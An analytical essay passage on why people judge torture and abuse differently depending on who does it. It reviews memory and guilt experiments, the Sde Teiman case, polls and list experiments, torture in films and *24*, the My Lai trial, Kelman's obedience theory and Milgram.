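A person's trust in her own side depends partly on what she remembers about it. Alin Coman, a psychologist at Princeton, and three colleagues studied how this kind of memory works. According to TIME magazine, 72 volunteers read stories, adapted from real incidents in Iraq and Afghanistan, in which a soldier abused a prisoner. Each story gave the soldier's reason. In some the prisoner had thrown food in the cafeteria, and in others he had refused to answer questions about an imminent attack. The soldier was either an American called Jim Green or an enemy called Jawid Gawri, whose victim was American.

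The volunteers then watched videos of actors retelling the stories without the reasons. Hearing only part of a story again tends to make the rest harder to recall, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. When the volunteers later described the incidents in as much detail as they could, they were more likely to have forgotten Jawid's reasons than Jim's. Coman, Stone and colleagues (2014), in *Justifying atrocities*, interpret this as motivated recall, meaning that people remember what suits them.

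Everyone had read the reasons, so the two groups started with comparable information. If people regularly remember why their own soldiers hurt someone but forget why the enemy did, they will come to believe that their own side tortures for a reason and the enemy out of cruelty. Someone who believes this would sincerely say that she trusts her own country's service because of its record, even though her trust would come partly from loyalty.

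A volunteer who already expected American soldiers to have reasons may have remembered the reasons more easily because they fitted that expectation, in which case trust shaped memory rather than the reverse. Remembering a reason also doesn't always improve a volunteer's opinion of the soldier. Someone who recalls that Jim half-drowned a man for throwing his lunch may think worse of Jim than someone who has forgotten why he did it.

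Vedantam mentions a memory study by Katie Rotella and Jennifer Richeson that almost completely avoids the question of trust. American volunteers read about violence against Native Americans in the colonial period, committed either by "European settlers" or by "early Americans". These are two names for the same people, so there was no difference in conduct or reliability to infer. The volunteers who read "early Americans" were far more likely to forget what they had read about the harm. This is close to a pure framing effect, though on memory rather than moral judgement.

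### How the victim's pain makes him look guilty

People also have to estimate guilt, and the ice-water experiment suggests that their estimates depend on how closely they are involved in the torture. Gray and Wegner (2010), in *Torture and judgments of guilt*, explain the accusation against the woman with her hand in the water. She was an actress who had rolled an eight-sided die, with nobody watching, to decide how much money she and a partner would receive. She reported an eight, which gave her the most money and her partner nothing.

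Some of the 82 participants met the woman briefly and then listened to her from the next room, which Gray and Wegner compare to the position of prison staff. Others never met her and heard a recording, like members of the public listening to the radio. In each group, some heard her whimper and others heard her bear the cold calmly. The participants then rated how guilty and immoral she seemed from 1 to 5.

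| Average rating of her guilt | She seems calm | She seems in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Listener next door, who has met her | 2.43 | 3.10 |
| Listener to a recording | 2.83 | 2.35 |

Her pain raised the guilt ratings of the listeners next door by 0.67 and lowered those of the distant listeners by 0.48. Being close to the torture didn't make people harsher in general, since the listeners next door thought her less guilty than the distant listeners did when she stayed calm. Even the highest average, 3.10, is barely above the midpoint, so the people next door were mostly unsure whether she had cheated.

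The chance that she had really rolled an eight was the same in all four conditions. Cheats may feel pain more or less than other people, but that would be just as true for someone listening to a recording. At least one group therefore drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. Gray and Wegner attribute the first group's ratings to complicity. They think the distant listeners, who had nothing to justify, saw someone in pain as a victim and therefore as innocent.

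The experiment had only about 20 people in each condition. The people next door had also met the woman and believed they were hearing her live, so complicity may not have been what made the difference. Still, 18 independent observers all judged the people next door more complicit in the torture than those who heard the recording.

If complicity is the explanation, it might also explain why Tarrant and colleagues found that readers blamed the victim more when their own country had tortured him. Citizens may feel some responsibility for what their country's agents do. Gray and Wegner suggest that people who voted for the current leader might feel a stronger need to justify the government's actions, but they did not test this. A newspaper reader is about as physically distant from the torture as the radio listener in Gray and Wegner's study, so by their theory a reader who felt no complicity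 should find a suffering victim more innocent, whoever was torturing him.

In Harvard Magazine, Gray imagines an official who has approved torture, sees pictures of the prisoners in a confidential file and concludes from their pain that they must be guilty. The torture then seems to have worked, so the official approves more of it. This is a problem for anyone who trusts a security service because its officers are confident that they hold the right people, since some of that confidence may come from the torture.

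### The prosecution at Sde Teiman

In real disputes people argue about loyalty and trust at the same time, and usually about the facts as well, as they did in the case of the Israeli reservists at Sde Teiman. Sde Teiman is a military base in southern Israel where the army first held many of the Palestinians it detained in Gaza after October 2023. The case made Israelis decide how to judge their own soldiers when they were accused of hurting a captive from the other side. The alleged abuse took place during a body search, so it was not interrogational torture, and Israel's law on interrogation was not at issue.

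*End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case* (Shany and Cohen, 2026) sets out the allegations. On 5 July 2024, members of Force 100, a riot-control squad for military prisons, searched a Palestinian detainee. Physicians later found broken ribs, an injured lung and a tear in his rectum. Military police collected about 100 witness statements and seized video of part of the incident. According to the indictment, five soldiers hit and kicked him and used a baton and a Taser, and one stabbed him in the buttock with a sharp object. The suspects said he had forcibly resisted a routine search.

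When military police arrested nine reservists on 29 July 2024, right-wing demonstrators, including members of parliament, protested across the country, and some broke into the base. A week later, a television channel broadcast part of the video. The military's chief lawyer, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, had secretly ordered the leak. In her resignation letter more than a year later, she said she had wanted to counter false claims that her officers had no evidence. In February 2025 she charged five of the soldiers with aggravated abuse and causing serious injury. She did not charge them with a sexual offence, although AP's *Israeli military drops charges against soldiers accused of sexually assaulting Palestinian detainee* (2026) and other reports describe the allegations as sexual assault.

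The five soldiers never stood trial, because Tomer-Yerushalmi's successor, Itay Ofir, withdrew the indictment in March 2026. The IDF's *Decision of the Military Advocate General to Order the Withdrawal* gives his reasons. Shields hid most of the soldiers' actions from the camera. The detainee had given differing accounts of his injuries. Israel had also released him to Gaza in October 2025 as part of the hostage agreement, so he might never be available for cross-examination. Ofir also thought that the leak and an investigator's television interview about the evidence had damaged the soldiers' right to a fair trial.

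IDF's *The Military Advocate General's Decision to Withdraw the Indictment* (2026) says that Ofir found the evidence "grave and very troubling", and he did not say that the soldiers were innocent. But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Israel Katz welcomed the withdrawal and called the original charges a "blood libel". Katz added that the chief lawyer's role was to protect Israeli soldiers, not the rights of dangerous Hamas terrorists. According to Israel National News, he also met the soldiers and told the army to work towards returning them to reserve duty.

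Katz made two different claims. The first, that the charges were a libel, implies that the soldiers did nothing that needs excusing, and whether to believe it depends on the evidence and on whom one trusts. The second, about the chief lawyer's role, is a claim about loyalty. It would apply even if the soldiers had done everything in the indictment, so better evidence against them would not answer it.

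The critics also disagree to some extent. Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2026) called the withdrawal another "unconscionable chapter" in a long history of impunity for crimes against Palestinians. Shany and Cohen, two Israeli law professors, are more cautious. They accept that the weak evidence and the leak together can perhaps justify Ofir's decision. But they ask why nobody arranged for the detainee to testify before his release, and they see no sign that prosecutors later tried to bring him back. They also suggest that prosecutors determined to see the case through could have sought a plea bargain.

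The army does prosecute such abuse, but rarely. In February 2025 a court sentenced another reservist, under a plea bargain, to seven months in prison for severely abusing a detainee at Sde Teiman. According to army figures from May 2025 cited by Shany and Cohen, the war had led to about 60 criminal investigations, excluding those into looting, and two prosecutions.

On 31 August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Force 100 soldiers implicated in Sde Teiman Affair sue IDF, police, others* reported that the soldiers were demanding 18 million shekels from 17 people and institutions, including Tomer-Yerushalmi, the attorney general, the army and a television reporter. They allege wrongful arrest, false accusations and defamation. By then the High Court had also frozen the proceedings against Tomer-Yerushalmi over the leak, The Jerusalem Post reported separately. Yoaz (2026), in *אחרי גניזת כתב האישום,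 "כוח 100" מחזיר בעצמו את שדה תימן*, argues that the withdrawal of the indictment was not an acquittal, and that the soldiers' own lawsuit could bring the evidence against them back into court. No court has decided whether the five men did what they were charged with.

### What the Israeli polls can and cannot show

In August 2024, shortly after the arrests, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies asked the public how to deal with soldiers who abuse detainees. Among Jewish Israelis, 65% said commanders should deal with them "disciplinarily", 21% wanted a criminal trial and 14% did not know. A widely shared social media post claimed that the 65% said soldiers should rape prisoners. Reuters' *Israeli opinion poll mistranslated as saying soldiers ‘should rape prisoners’* (2024) points out that none of the answers mentioned rape or Palestinian prisoners, and that the question was about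 how to discipline soldiers for abuse, not whether abuse was acceptable.

Even with a correct translation, it is hard to say what the 65% meant. Some may have thought the accused soldiers innocent and the affair exaggerated. Others may have believed the allegations and considered a commander's punishment severe enough, or cared little about what happened to a man they took to be a terrorist. In the same survey, 47% of Israeli Jews thought Israel should not obey international law and moral values in the war in Gaza (Mulla, 2024, *Half of Israeli Jews say Israel should not obey international law*). These respondents might oppose a trial however strong the evidence was.

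Trust in the army is a plausible part of the explanation. The Media Line reports a July 2025 poll in which 70% of Jewish Israelis trusted the army's figures for Palestinian civilian casualties, while most Arab Israelis were sceptical. But many Arab citizens also identify with the detainee as a fellow Palestinian, and the two groups often follow different news media and vote for different parties. If Arab citizens are more willing to put soldiers on trial, any of these differences could be the reason.

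Comparing Jewish Israelis with one another doesn't solve the problem. In a poll that The Jerusalem Post reported, 80% of Jews on the left trusted the army's senior command, against 62% on the right. Yet those who protested against the soldiers' arrests were mostly on the right. They trusted the soldiers and distrusted the senior officers prosecuting them. Because the soldiers and the officers belonged to the same army, neither trust in the army nor loyalty to the nation settles which of them an Israeli will support.

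Different kinds of loyalty to a country may have opposite effects on how people respond to its violence. Leidner and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Sonia Roccas, Yechiel Klar and Ido Liviatan, who confronted Israelis with violent acts by Israelis against Palestinians. Participants who glorified Israel felt less guilt and made more excuses, such as blaming the Palestinians, while those who were attached to Israel did the opposite. A survey that measured only how much people love their country would mix these two groups and might find no effect.

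An experimenter who decides by chance which story each person reads can expect the groups to be alike, on average, in their politics, their loyalties and the news they follow. If their judgements then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the story. The August 2024 poll could not isolate the effect of trusting the army or identifying with its soldiers in this way, because the Israelis who answered it already had their loyalties, which are related to their politics, the news they follow and much else about them. The pollsters also did not ask what should happen to another country's soldiers who had done the same thing, so there was no comparison group.

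Pollsters could add such a comparison using a case less famous than Sde Teiman, about which almost every Israeli already has an opinion. In 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *RESERVISTS CHARGED*, prosecutors accused three reservists of taking a handcuffed and blindfolded detainee from Gaza to a shower room at the Naftali detention facility and abusing him there. Half the respondents could read that account without the name of the prison, and the other half could read that Egyptian soldiers had done the same to the same man. Asking everyone how likely the man was to belong to Hamas would help show how much of any difference between the two groups came from trust.

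## Intelligence agents in surveys and heroes in films

People may also trust some of their own country's officials more than others with a captive. The political scientists Sarah Croco, Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore tested this in a nationally representative survey of about 1,200 Americans. They showed each respondent a list of government agencies and asked how many should have the authority "to whip detainees while questioning them". OpenGlobalRights reports that 35% would give it to at least one agency when the list included intelligence agencies, and 22% when it did not.

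The survey asked respondents only how many agencies, not which ones. Researchers call this a list experiment, and they use it when people might be ashamed to answer a direct question honestly. In *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?*, Moore (2013) reports that half of the respondents saw a list of judges, police officers, soldiers and immigration officials. The other half saw the same list plus intelligence agencies.

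The researchers asked about whipping because it leaves scars. Conrad and Moore had compared many countries and found, to Moore's surprise, that governments chosen in free and fair elections used more torture that leaves marks on the body and less that doesn't. They suspected that such governments have little need to hide torture from voters, because most voters don't expect to be tortured.

### What a longer list does to the answers

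The 35% and 22% are hard to compare because the first comes from a list of five agencies and the second from a list of four. Someone who would let soldiers whip detainees answers "at least one" to either list. Adding intelligence agents can therefore raise the total only by including people who would accept them and none of the other four. The 13-point difference estimates the share of Americans who would let intelligence agents, but nobody else on the list, whip detainees. The share who would let intelligence agents do it at all must be larger if some people who accept soldiers or policemen also accept intelligence agents.

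The usual analysis of a list experiment avoids this problem by comparing the average number of agencies people accept from each list. If the averages were, say, 0.4 for the short list and 0.6 for the long one, about 20% of people would accept intelligence agencies. But this would not show that intelligence agencies are special, since any other fifth agency would also have some supporters. A commenter on Moore's post wondered how many people would let Martians whip detainees, but adding an ordinary agency, such as the prison service, to the short list would be a more useful comparison.

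Moore's post allows a rough estimate of how much an ordinary agency would add to the share of people who accept at least one. In the half of the sample with the short list, 23% accepted at least one agency and 11% accepted at least two, so 12% accepted exactly one. If the four agencies were equally popular, each would be the only choice of 3%. A fifth agency of the same popularity would then add at most three points to the 23%.

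Intelligence agencies added more than that, but the two accounts differ on how much. Moore reported 29% for the long list, a gap of six points, less than half the gap in OpenGlobalRights. Moore was describing a first look at the data, and neither account explains the change. If about 600 people saw each list, the gap has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. Chance could then easily explain why Moore's gap is larger than the three points for an ordinary agency, but not why the later gap is ten points larger. However, the four agencies are unlikely to be equally popular. If soldiers were the only choice of most of the 12%, a fifth agency as popular as soldiers would add well over three points.

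OpenGlobalRights called the study unpublished. The researchers, joined by Brad Gomez, later published an article from the project, *Threat Perception and American Support for Torture* (Croco, Conrad and colleagues, 2017). Its abstract reported two other results: Americans were considerably more supportive of torture when the detainee had an Arabic name and when the alleged crime was terrorism. The finding about intelligence agencies is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the precise percentages make it seem.

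The experiment with names offers another explanation for the intelligence agencies' lead. Respondents answered a question about a man who refused to identify himself after the police stopped him for a traffic violation. A computer randomly named him William Shaw, Hector Gonzalez or Ahmad Nazari. The question described tactics that would inflict "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental", which is close to the wording of the UN Convention. Respondents were much more willing to let the government use such tactics on Nazari. The researchers had predicted this because many Americans associate Arabs with terrorism. They expected a smaller increase for Gonzalez, since prejudice against Latinos has less to do with national security.

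Nothing in the traffic case suggests terrorism, so anyone who thought Nazari was dangerous must have got the idea from his name. The name of an agency could have a similar effect. The whipping question doesn't say who the detainees are, and respondents who read "immigration officials" will probably picture a different prisoner from those who read "intelligence agencies". Respondents may trust both agencies equally and still answer differently, because they imagine immigration officials holding a man without a visa and intelligence officers holding a man with a bomb. To test whether respondents trust intelligence officers more, the question would have had to describe the same prisoner in each agency's custody.

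### Torture in popular films

Many Americans have seen a film hero question a prisoner, though few have seen a real intelligence officer do it. For *Wait, There's Torture in Zootopia?*, Delehanty and Kearns watched the 20 highest-grossing films in North American cinemas for each year from 2008 to 2017 and coded every torture scene. The title refers to a Disney cartoon in which a rabbit police officer needs to find out where criminals drop off poisonous flowers. She goes to a crime boss, whose polar bears hold one of the criminals' helpers over a hole in the ice until he tells them.

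Delehanty and Kearns adapted the UN Convention's definition of torture to films. They counted severe pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts on a particular, unwilling victim who isn't fighting back and can't reasonably get away. Animals and aliens counted as victims if they could talk. The torturer did not have to be an official, because Delehanty and Kearns saw no reason why that would matter to a viewer who sees torture work. Both coded the same three films to check that they applied the definition alike, and their agreement was high. They left out scenes where it was unclear whether the treatment was torture.

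The 200 films contained 284 torture scenes. At least one scene appeared in 59.5% of the films, including three of the seven rated suitable for all ages. In 187 of the scenes, the torturer wanted to get information from the victim or make him do something, and the torture worked in 72.7% of these. The victim was unable to comply in only 13.5%.

These rates make torture look very dependable. The trusted service in the invented bomb example had the right captive 90% of the time, but made him talk in time in only half of those cases. Film torturers have a victim who can comply about 87% of the time. If victims who can't comply never satisfy them, they succeed with about 84% of those who can (0.727 ÷ 0.865). A viewer who unconsciously based her estimates on films would therefore expect torture to work more often than one who trusted that service.

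Villains did 61.3% of the torturing and heroes 34.9%. The table compares them using *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What happens in the scene | Heroes compared with villains | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| The torture responds to a specific threat to someone's life | more often | 1.05 |
| The victim is a woman | less often | 0.60 |
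| The torturer gets what he wants | more often | 0.31 |
| The victim is unable to comply | no clear difference | not reported |

Together, the first *d* and the totals imply that heroes were responding to a specific threat in roughly a third of their torture scenes, and villains in 2% or 3% of theirs. The difference in success rates is much smaller, at about 81% for heroes and 68% for villains, and it is uncertain. Delehanty and Kearns used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would only just have reached the usual threshold for significance. Both tests treat the scenes as independent, although one film had 14 of them and scenes in the same film share a plot and a writer.

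The film hero differs from the villain mainly in his reason for torturing. Heroes were more likely than villains to torture for information or cooperation, and less likely to do it purely as punishment. The hero is only a little better at torture than the villain, and no better at choosing a victim who can comply. A viewer who excuses the hero and condemns the villain may therefore be consistent, since the scriptwriter has given the hero a life to save. She is wrong only if she assumes that a real officer has a life to save because he is on the hero's side.

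Films don't offer a simple explanation for the survey result about intelligence agencies, because most film torturers don't work for an agency. In 58.1% of the scenes, the torturer was not a public official, even under a broad definition that included officials of imaginary governments on other planets. A count of scenes also doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. Delehanty and Kearns themselves suggest that studios may put torture in films because audiences already accept it when it works. To learn whether watching torture makes people more willing to accept it, researchers have to run experiments in which they choose what each person watches.

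### Experiments with clips from *24*

The obvious series to test was *24*, which first aired less than two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its hero, Jack Bauer, is an American counterterrorism agent who often has only hours to stop an attack and often tortures the suspect who can tell him how. In one episode he gets a detainee to talk by making him watch what appears to be a live video of his child's execution, which is in fact staged.

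For *If torture is wrong, what about 24?*, Kearns and Young (2017) showed 150 students clips from the series. According to their article on Good Authority, a political science site, the students first gave their opinion of torture, and then each watched one of three clips, chosen at random. One showed torture producing information that stopped an attack, another showed torture producing no such information, and the third showed an interrogation without torture. To disguise the study's purpose, Kearns and Young also had everyone watch videos and answer questions about other issues, including an oil pipeline and the legalisation of marijuana. Finally, they asked about torture again and offered the students two petitions to Congress, one supporting torture and one opposing it.

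Students who saw torture work became more supportive of it, while those who saw the second clip hardly changed their views. Young and Kearns concluded that evidence of failure doesn't reduce support. But Pacific Standard's *Can Jack Bauer Convince You to Torture?* reports that the second clip stopped before the audience could see whether the torture had worked. If so, students who knew *24* could easily have assumed that Bauer got his answer. Also, only about 50 students saw each clip, too few to rule out a modest change.

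Accounts of the petitions differ. The article's abstract says that students who saw torture, whether or not it worked, were more likely to sign "a petition on torture", but does not specify which petition. Pacific Standard says that everyone who saw torture became more likely to sign the petition in favour. In Good Authority, Kearns and Young say this only of the students who saw torture work, and say that the others were no less likely to sign a petition that matched their beliefs. The clips may therefore have made some opponents of torture more willing to act on their opposition, which a count of all signatures would not show.

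The effect on attitudes held up better than the effect on petitions. Delehanty and Kearns report that Kearns and Young repeated the experiment with a roughly representative sample of American adults, and that support for torture again rose among those who watched it work. This time some participants watched a fist fight, and their support for torture fell, which counts against the idea that any violent scene makes people more accepting of violence.

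A separate experiment also found that success matters. *Primetime Torture* (Silver, 2015), a master's thesis at Ohio State University, compared three clips: one in which torture produced urgent information, one in which it failed, and one that was equally dramatic but contained no torture. The successful torture had the most influence on people who had been less supportive of torture and less convinced that it works. This makes sense, since seeing Bauer succeed adds little for people who are already sure that torture works.

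Ordinary films may have no such effect. In *The Fast & The Furious...Torturous?*, Kearns and Delehanty (2021) showed American adults scenes from popular films with four different age ratings. The participants recognised the torture scenes as torture, but watching them did not change support for the practice. This makes it harder to explain public opinion by the number of torture scenes in films. The clips that did change opinions came from *24*, a series about counterterrorism. It never finished a season among the 20 most watched American programmes, so most people who accept torture have probably seen little of it.

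None of this shows how long the effect of a clip lasts. Kearns and Young asked their students about torture again after the videos but report no later follow-up. A viewer who approves of torture just after seeing the rescue may return to her old opinion within a week. Regular viewers of *24*, however, watched Bauer for years, and a study using a single clip cannot measure the effect of that. In an American University interview about *Tortured Logic*, Young says that few people's views on torture are malleable enough to change at all.

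Politicians may influence views on torture more than scriptwriters do. Jonathan Ladd, a political scientist quoted by Pacific Standard, argues that people tend to take their opinions from politicians who share their general outlook. The defence of torture in *24* could itself have come from what American politicians and officials were saying at the time. Someone who admires those politicians might enjoy the series and support torture without either causing the other. Politicians' influence can't explain why people shown different clips responded differently, because Kearns and Young assigned the clips at random, but it could explain most of the support for torture outside the laboratory.

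### Fiction as a source of background assumptions

The clips varied whether torture was shown and whether it worked, but not who the torturer was. The experiments therefore support the claim that fiction can change what people believe about the results of torture, but they don't test whether it makes people trust a particular kind of agent. To test that, Kearns and Young would have needed a clip in which a villain tortures someone and gets information just as quickly. If that clip increased support for torture as much as Bauer's did, viewers would seem to be learning that torture works. If it had no effect or reduced support, Bauer himself would matter, perhaps because viewers trust him or share his aim.

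Fiction might also affect how long people expect an interrogation to take. The political scientist Ron Hassner, who ran the two surveys on arguments against torture, thinks heroic portrayals in the media are a large part of why Americans believe in torture. *Stop Trying to Convince Americans that Torture Doesn't Work* (Hassner, 2022) reports that 67% of people in the first survey expected waterboarding to produce intelligence within minutes or hours, which is about as long as Bauer ever has. In the second, 68% expected sleep deprivation to do so within days. Hassner says that in reality it can take weeks or months. The surveys did not ask what people watched, so they do not show where these beliefs came from.

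People's verdicts depend on this belief. When Hassner told supporters of sleep deprivation in the second survey that the interrogation might last a month, support dropped from 76% to less than half of everyone surveyed. Asked for their reasons, 61% chose the answer that a month is too long to keep someone awake, while fewer than 35% chose answers about the information being out of date or too late to stop the attack. The story hadn't said how long the interrogation would take, and many of them had evidently assumed it would be much shorter.

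It is harder to say whether films are also wrong about how often torture works. Young told Political Violence at a Glance, in *Questions on Torture with Joe Young*, that all the interrogators he and Kearns interviewed for their book agreed that it doesn't work. Hassner disagrees, and cites records of the Spanish Inquisition in Toledo, which tortured 123 people between 1575 and 1610. Of these, 29% gave evidence that the court considered useful. Between 1899 and 1902, about two thirds of the insurgents whom American soldiers subjected to water torture in the Philippines revealed where weapons were hidden. That is not far below the 72.7% in films. But these rates are for very different captives and demands, and an inquisitor's opinion of what evidence was useful is a poor guide to what would stop a bomb.

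A viewer may also come to expect that the agent has caught the right man. Bauer is close to the ideal torturer in critics' accounts of the ticking bomb story. He is skilled, he acts to save lives, and the audience often knows that his suspect is guilty. According to American University, Kearns and Young complain that he doesn't struggle psychologically or physically with what he has done. In 2007 Patrick Finnegan, an American general, worried that the series was a bad influence on troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, so he met the producers and encouraged them to show torture backfiring. Such scenes might correct viewers' beliefs about whether torture works, but they would do less to reduce viewers' confidence in the torturer if Bauer still had the right man every time and the plan failed for some other reason.

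Prominent people have cited *24* when discussing real cases. Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, pointed out in 2007 that Jack Bauer had saved Los Angeles and hundreds of thousands of lives, and asked, "Are you going to convict Jack Bauer?" A juror who had watched the programme would have strong grounds for acquitting Bauer because she would have seen the plot, the suspect and the rescue, whereas in a real officer's trial she would have to rely on what his lawyers could prove.

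Bill Clinton, also in 2007, used the series to compare ways of controlling torture. Delehanty and Kearns recount his observation that the president in *24* gets into trouble whenever he approves something, whereas it "always seems to work better" when Bauer acts without permission and accepts the consequences. Bauer's approach works better in the series because the writers decide whom he catches and what the captive knows.

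## Lieutenant Calley and blame for obeying orders

Jack Bauer often tortures without permission, but real torturers more often have some official backing, so they can say they were following orders. The best early evidence of how the public responds to that plea comes from the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers shot hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Three years later a court-martial convicted one officer, Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had obeyed his captain. His trial led Americans to argue about how far an order excuses the man who carries it out. Most of Calley's victims were unarmed and under guard, as a torturer's victim is, though the killings were not interrogational torture, because nobody wanted information from the villagers.

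### The killings and the trial

Calley led a platoon in Charlie Company, which had lost men to mines and booby traps around My Lai. On 15 March, after a memorial service for some of them, Captain Ernest Medina briefed the company on the next day's attack. According to intelligence reports, an enemy battalion would be there and the civilians would be away.

Witnesses disagreed about what Medina said next. Their testimony appears in the 1973 appeal ruling, which the ICRC's *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* reproduces. Medina testified that he told the men to burn the huts and kill the livestock, and that when someone asked about killing women and children, he said no and told them to "use common sense". Calley testified that Medina ordered them to kill every living thing, and later told him by radio to "waste" the villagers Calley had detained. Other witnesses gave some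 support to both versions.

The soldiers met no resistance. *The My Lai Massacre* (Kelman and Hamilton, 1989) describes how Calley told Private Paul Meadlo, who was guarding a group of villagers, that he knew what to do with them. Meadlo did not realise that Calley meant he should kill them. Calley came back, asked why they were still alive and began shooting. Meadlo joined in, crying as he fired. They then shot a second, larger group in a ditch. Private James Dursi, standing beside them, refused to fire, and another soldier refused to give Calley his machine gun. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed to rescue some of the villagers and ordered his crew to shoot the American troops if they fired on the villagers.

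These refusals weakened Calley's defence, because they showed that several ordinary soldiers had evidently seen that something was wrong. The judge told the jury that any order to kill unresisting captives was illegal, but that the law excuses a soldier who obeys an illegal order unless the soldier knows it is illegal or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would know. The jurors, all combat veterans, found Calley guilty of murdering at least 22 people, and he received a life sentence. The authorities later reduced it to 20 years and then to ten. He spent three years under house arrest in his apartment and got parole in 1975. The army also tried Medina and others but convicted only Calley.

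### Public reaction to the verdict

Most Americans objected to the verdict. In April 1971 Louis Harris and Associates polled 1,600 adults, of whom 65% disagreed with it and 24% agreed, according to Digital History, a University of Houston website. President Nixon commissioned another poll of 973 adults. Famous Trials, a collection of trial records, reports that 51% wanted him to free Calley, 28% wanted a much shorter sentence and 9% wanted to keep the life sentence.

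In a telephone poll of 522 adults for Newsweek, Gallup also asked people why they disapproved. The results below are from Digital History.

| View of the guilty verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve | 11% |
| Disapprove, because many others share the responsibility | 56% |
| Disapprove, because what happened was not a crime | 15% |
| Disapprove, for both reasons or another reason | 6% |
| No opinion | 11% |

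The reason "many others share the responsibility" is too vague to show that most Americans thought Calley's orders had shifted the blame to his superiors. People who gave it might have thought Calley was innocent because he had obeyed, or that he was guilty but less so than a man who killed on his own initiative. They might also have thought him fully guilty and objected that the army was punishing him alone. In that case they would want more trials, and would not think the order made Calley less guilty. In the same poll, 70% called him a scapegoat, which fits any of these views.

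Rothman (2016) writes that the verdict dismayed both supporters and opponents of the war. Presumably, many opponents wanted generals tried, while many supporters wanted nobody tried. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* (1971) reports that many Americans tried to turn Calley into a hero. Shared responsibility does not explain this, since Calley would still be guilty even if others were too. Loyalty to American soldiers probably explains much of it. The pollsters asked about one American officer who said he had orders, so they could not compare responses to him with responses to a foreign officer or an American who had no orders.

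### Who said they would have fired

Within a few weeks of the trial, the psychologists Herbert Kelman and Lee Lawrence (who later published as V. Lee Hamilton) surveyed a national sample of 990 adults to look more closely at people's reasons. They developed the results in a book, *Crimes of Obedience*, and defined a crime of obedience as an act that follows orders but that the larger community considers illegal or immoral.

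They found that people's views of the trial depended heavily on whether they held subordinates responsible for what they do under orders. People who did not hold subordinates responsible tended to disapprove of the trial, on the grounds that Calley had done what his role required. Those who approved most often said that individuals are responsible for their own actions. According to Kelman and Hamilton, the dominant view in the United States at the time was that subordinates are not responsible for what they do under orders.

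Survey respondents also said what they would do in Calley's position and what they thought most people would do. Tyler (1990) describes three groups in *The Social Psychology of Authority*, a review of the book.

| Group | Would most people shoot? | Would you? | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent shooters | yes | yes | A soldier has a duty to obey and is not responsible for the result. |
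| Consistent refusers | no | no | Nothing justifies killing civilians. |
| Deviant refusers | yes | no | I could not bring myself to do it. |

The deviant refusers make it harder to assume that a refusal reflects a moral principle. They thought the pressure to obey would make most people shoot, and explained their own refusal by their feelings about hurting people. Someone who thinks this way might well excuse Calley for lacking those feelings. The consistent refusers had less reason to excuse him, because they thought an ordinary person would have refused.

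Education was the strongest predictor of the answers. More educated people were less likely to say they would shoot and more likely to hold the subordinate responsible, even after Kelman and Hamilton controlled for other differences such as race and occupation. Tyler points out that educated people may know which answer sounds better, and that well-educated officials devised the policies behind the massacre. The answers are therefore weak evidence that educated people are less dangerous. Tyler also notes that the theory explains very little of the variation in people's views.

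Kelman and Hamilton were studying the standards people apply, and did not claim to have measured how people would actually behave at My Lai. A consistent shooter's answer is informative about those standards because someone who says he would have fired, and that most others would have too, is saying that Calley did what was expected of him.

### How orders weaken moral restraint

Kelman wanted to explain why people who are not sadists take part in such crimes. He and Hamilton argue that three processes weaken the restraints that would normally stop them.

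Their account begins with authorisation. When a legitimate authority orders violence, or lets it be known that violence is acceptable, people stop treating it as something they must decide about. They feel obliged to obey, and feel less guilt because they see themselves as extensions of the authority. An explicit order isn't necessary. American commanders in Vietnam measured success by the number of enemy dead and commonly counted any Vietnamese their troops killed as an enemy. Calley therefore had grounds to think his superiors would welcome a high count, whatever Medina told him.

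Routinisation then breaks the violence into small tasks, so there are few moments when anyone would ask whether it is right. Euphemisms help to make it routine, and Calley himself said My Lai was "no great deal". Finally, dehumanisation excludes the victims from the people protected by moral rules. Soldiers find it easier to kill villagers when they think of them as a category rather than as individuals.

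*The policy context of torture* (Kelman, 2005) applies this account to torture, with the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib as its main recent example. A government that feels threatened supplies the justification, and the torturer comes to believe that he is serving a "transcendent mission" to protect the state. The state's security services train torturers as professionals, who have their own names for techniques, sometimes work with a doctor present, and can take pride in doing the job well. The victims are enemies of the state, and so outside its protection. Kelman cites interviews with senior torturers in Latin America who regarded guerrillas as foreign agents once they had classed them as Communists.

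He also observes that torturers, like many readers of ticking bomb cases, assume the captive is guilty. In a real prison, the interrogator may assume this because he trusts his superiors, who may be relying on what earlier prisoners said under torture. An order can therefore assure the interrogator of the captive's guilt even when the superior who gave it knows no more than he does.

Kelman's account organises many cases, but it does not test the three processes. Dursi was in the same company as Meadlo, under the same lieutenant, and he refused. Five experiments reported by Valdesolo, Graham and Rai in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* also cast doubt on the part about dehumanisation. Seeing victims as less than human made people readier to harm them for some further gain, but not to harm them because it seemed morally right. If so, dehumanisation may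 matter more for an interrogator who only wants information than for one who wants a killer to suffer, because the second has to see his captive as a person who can be guilty.

### What Milgram's participants believed

The best-known evidence on authorisation comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which they did not know were fake. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that 25 of the 40 people in the first experiment obeyed to the end, though psychiatrists had predicted that only about one person in a thousand would.

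The legitimacy of the person giving instructions made a large difference. In one later variation, the experimenter left the room and an ordinary man, apparently another volunteer, proposed raising the shocks. Most participants refused to continue to the maximum shock, although the victim appeared to suffer just as much. They seem to have treated the scientist's instructions as a reason to continue and the volunteer's as only a suggestion.

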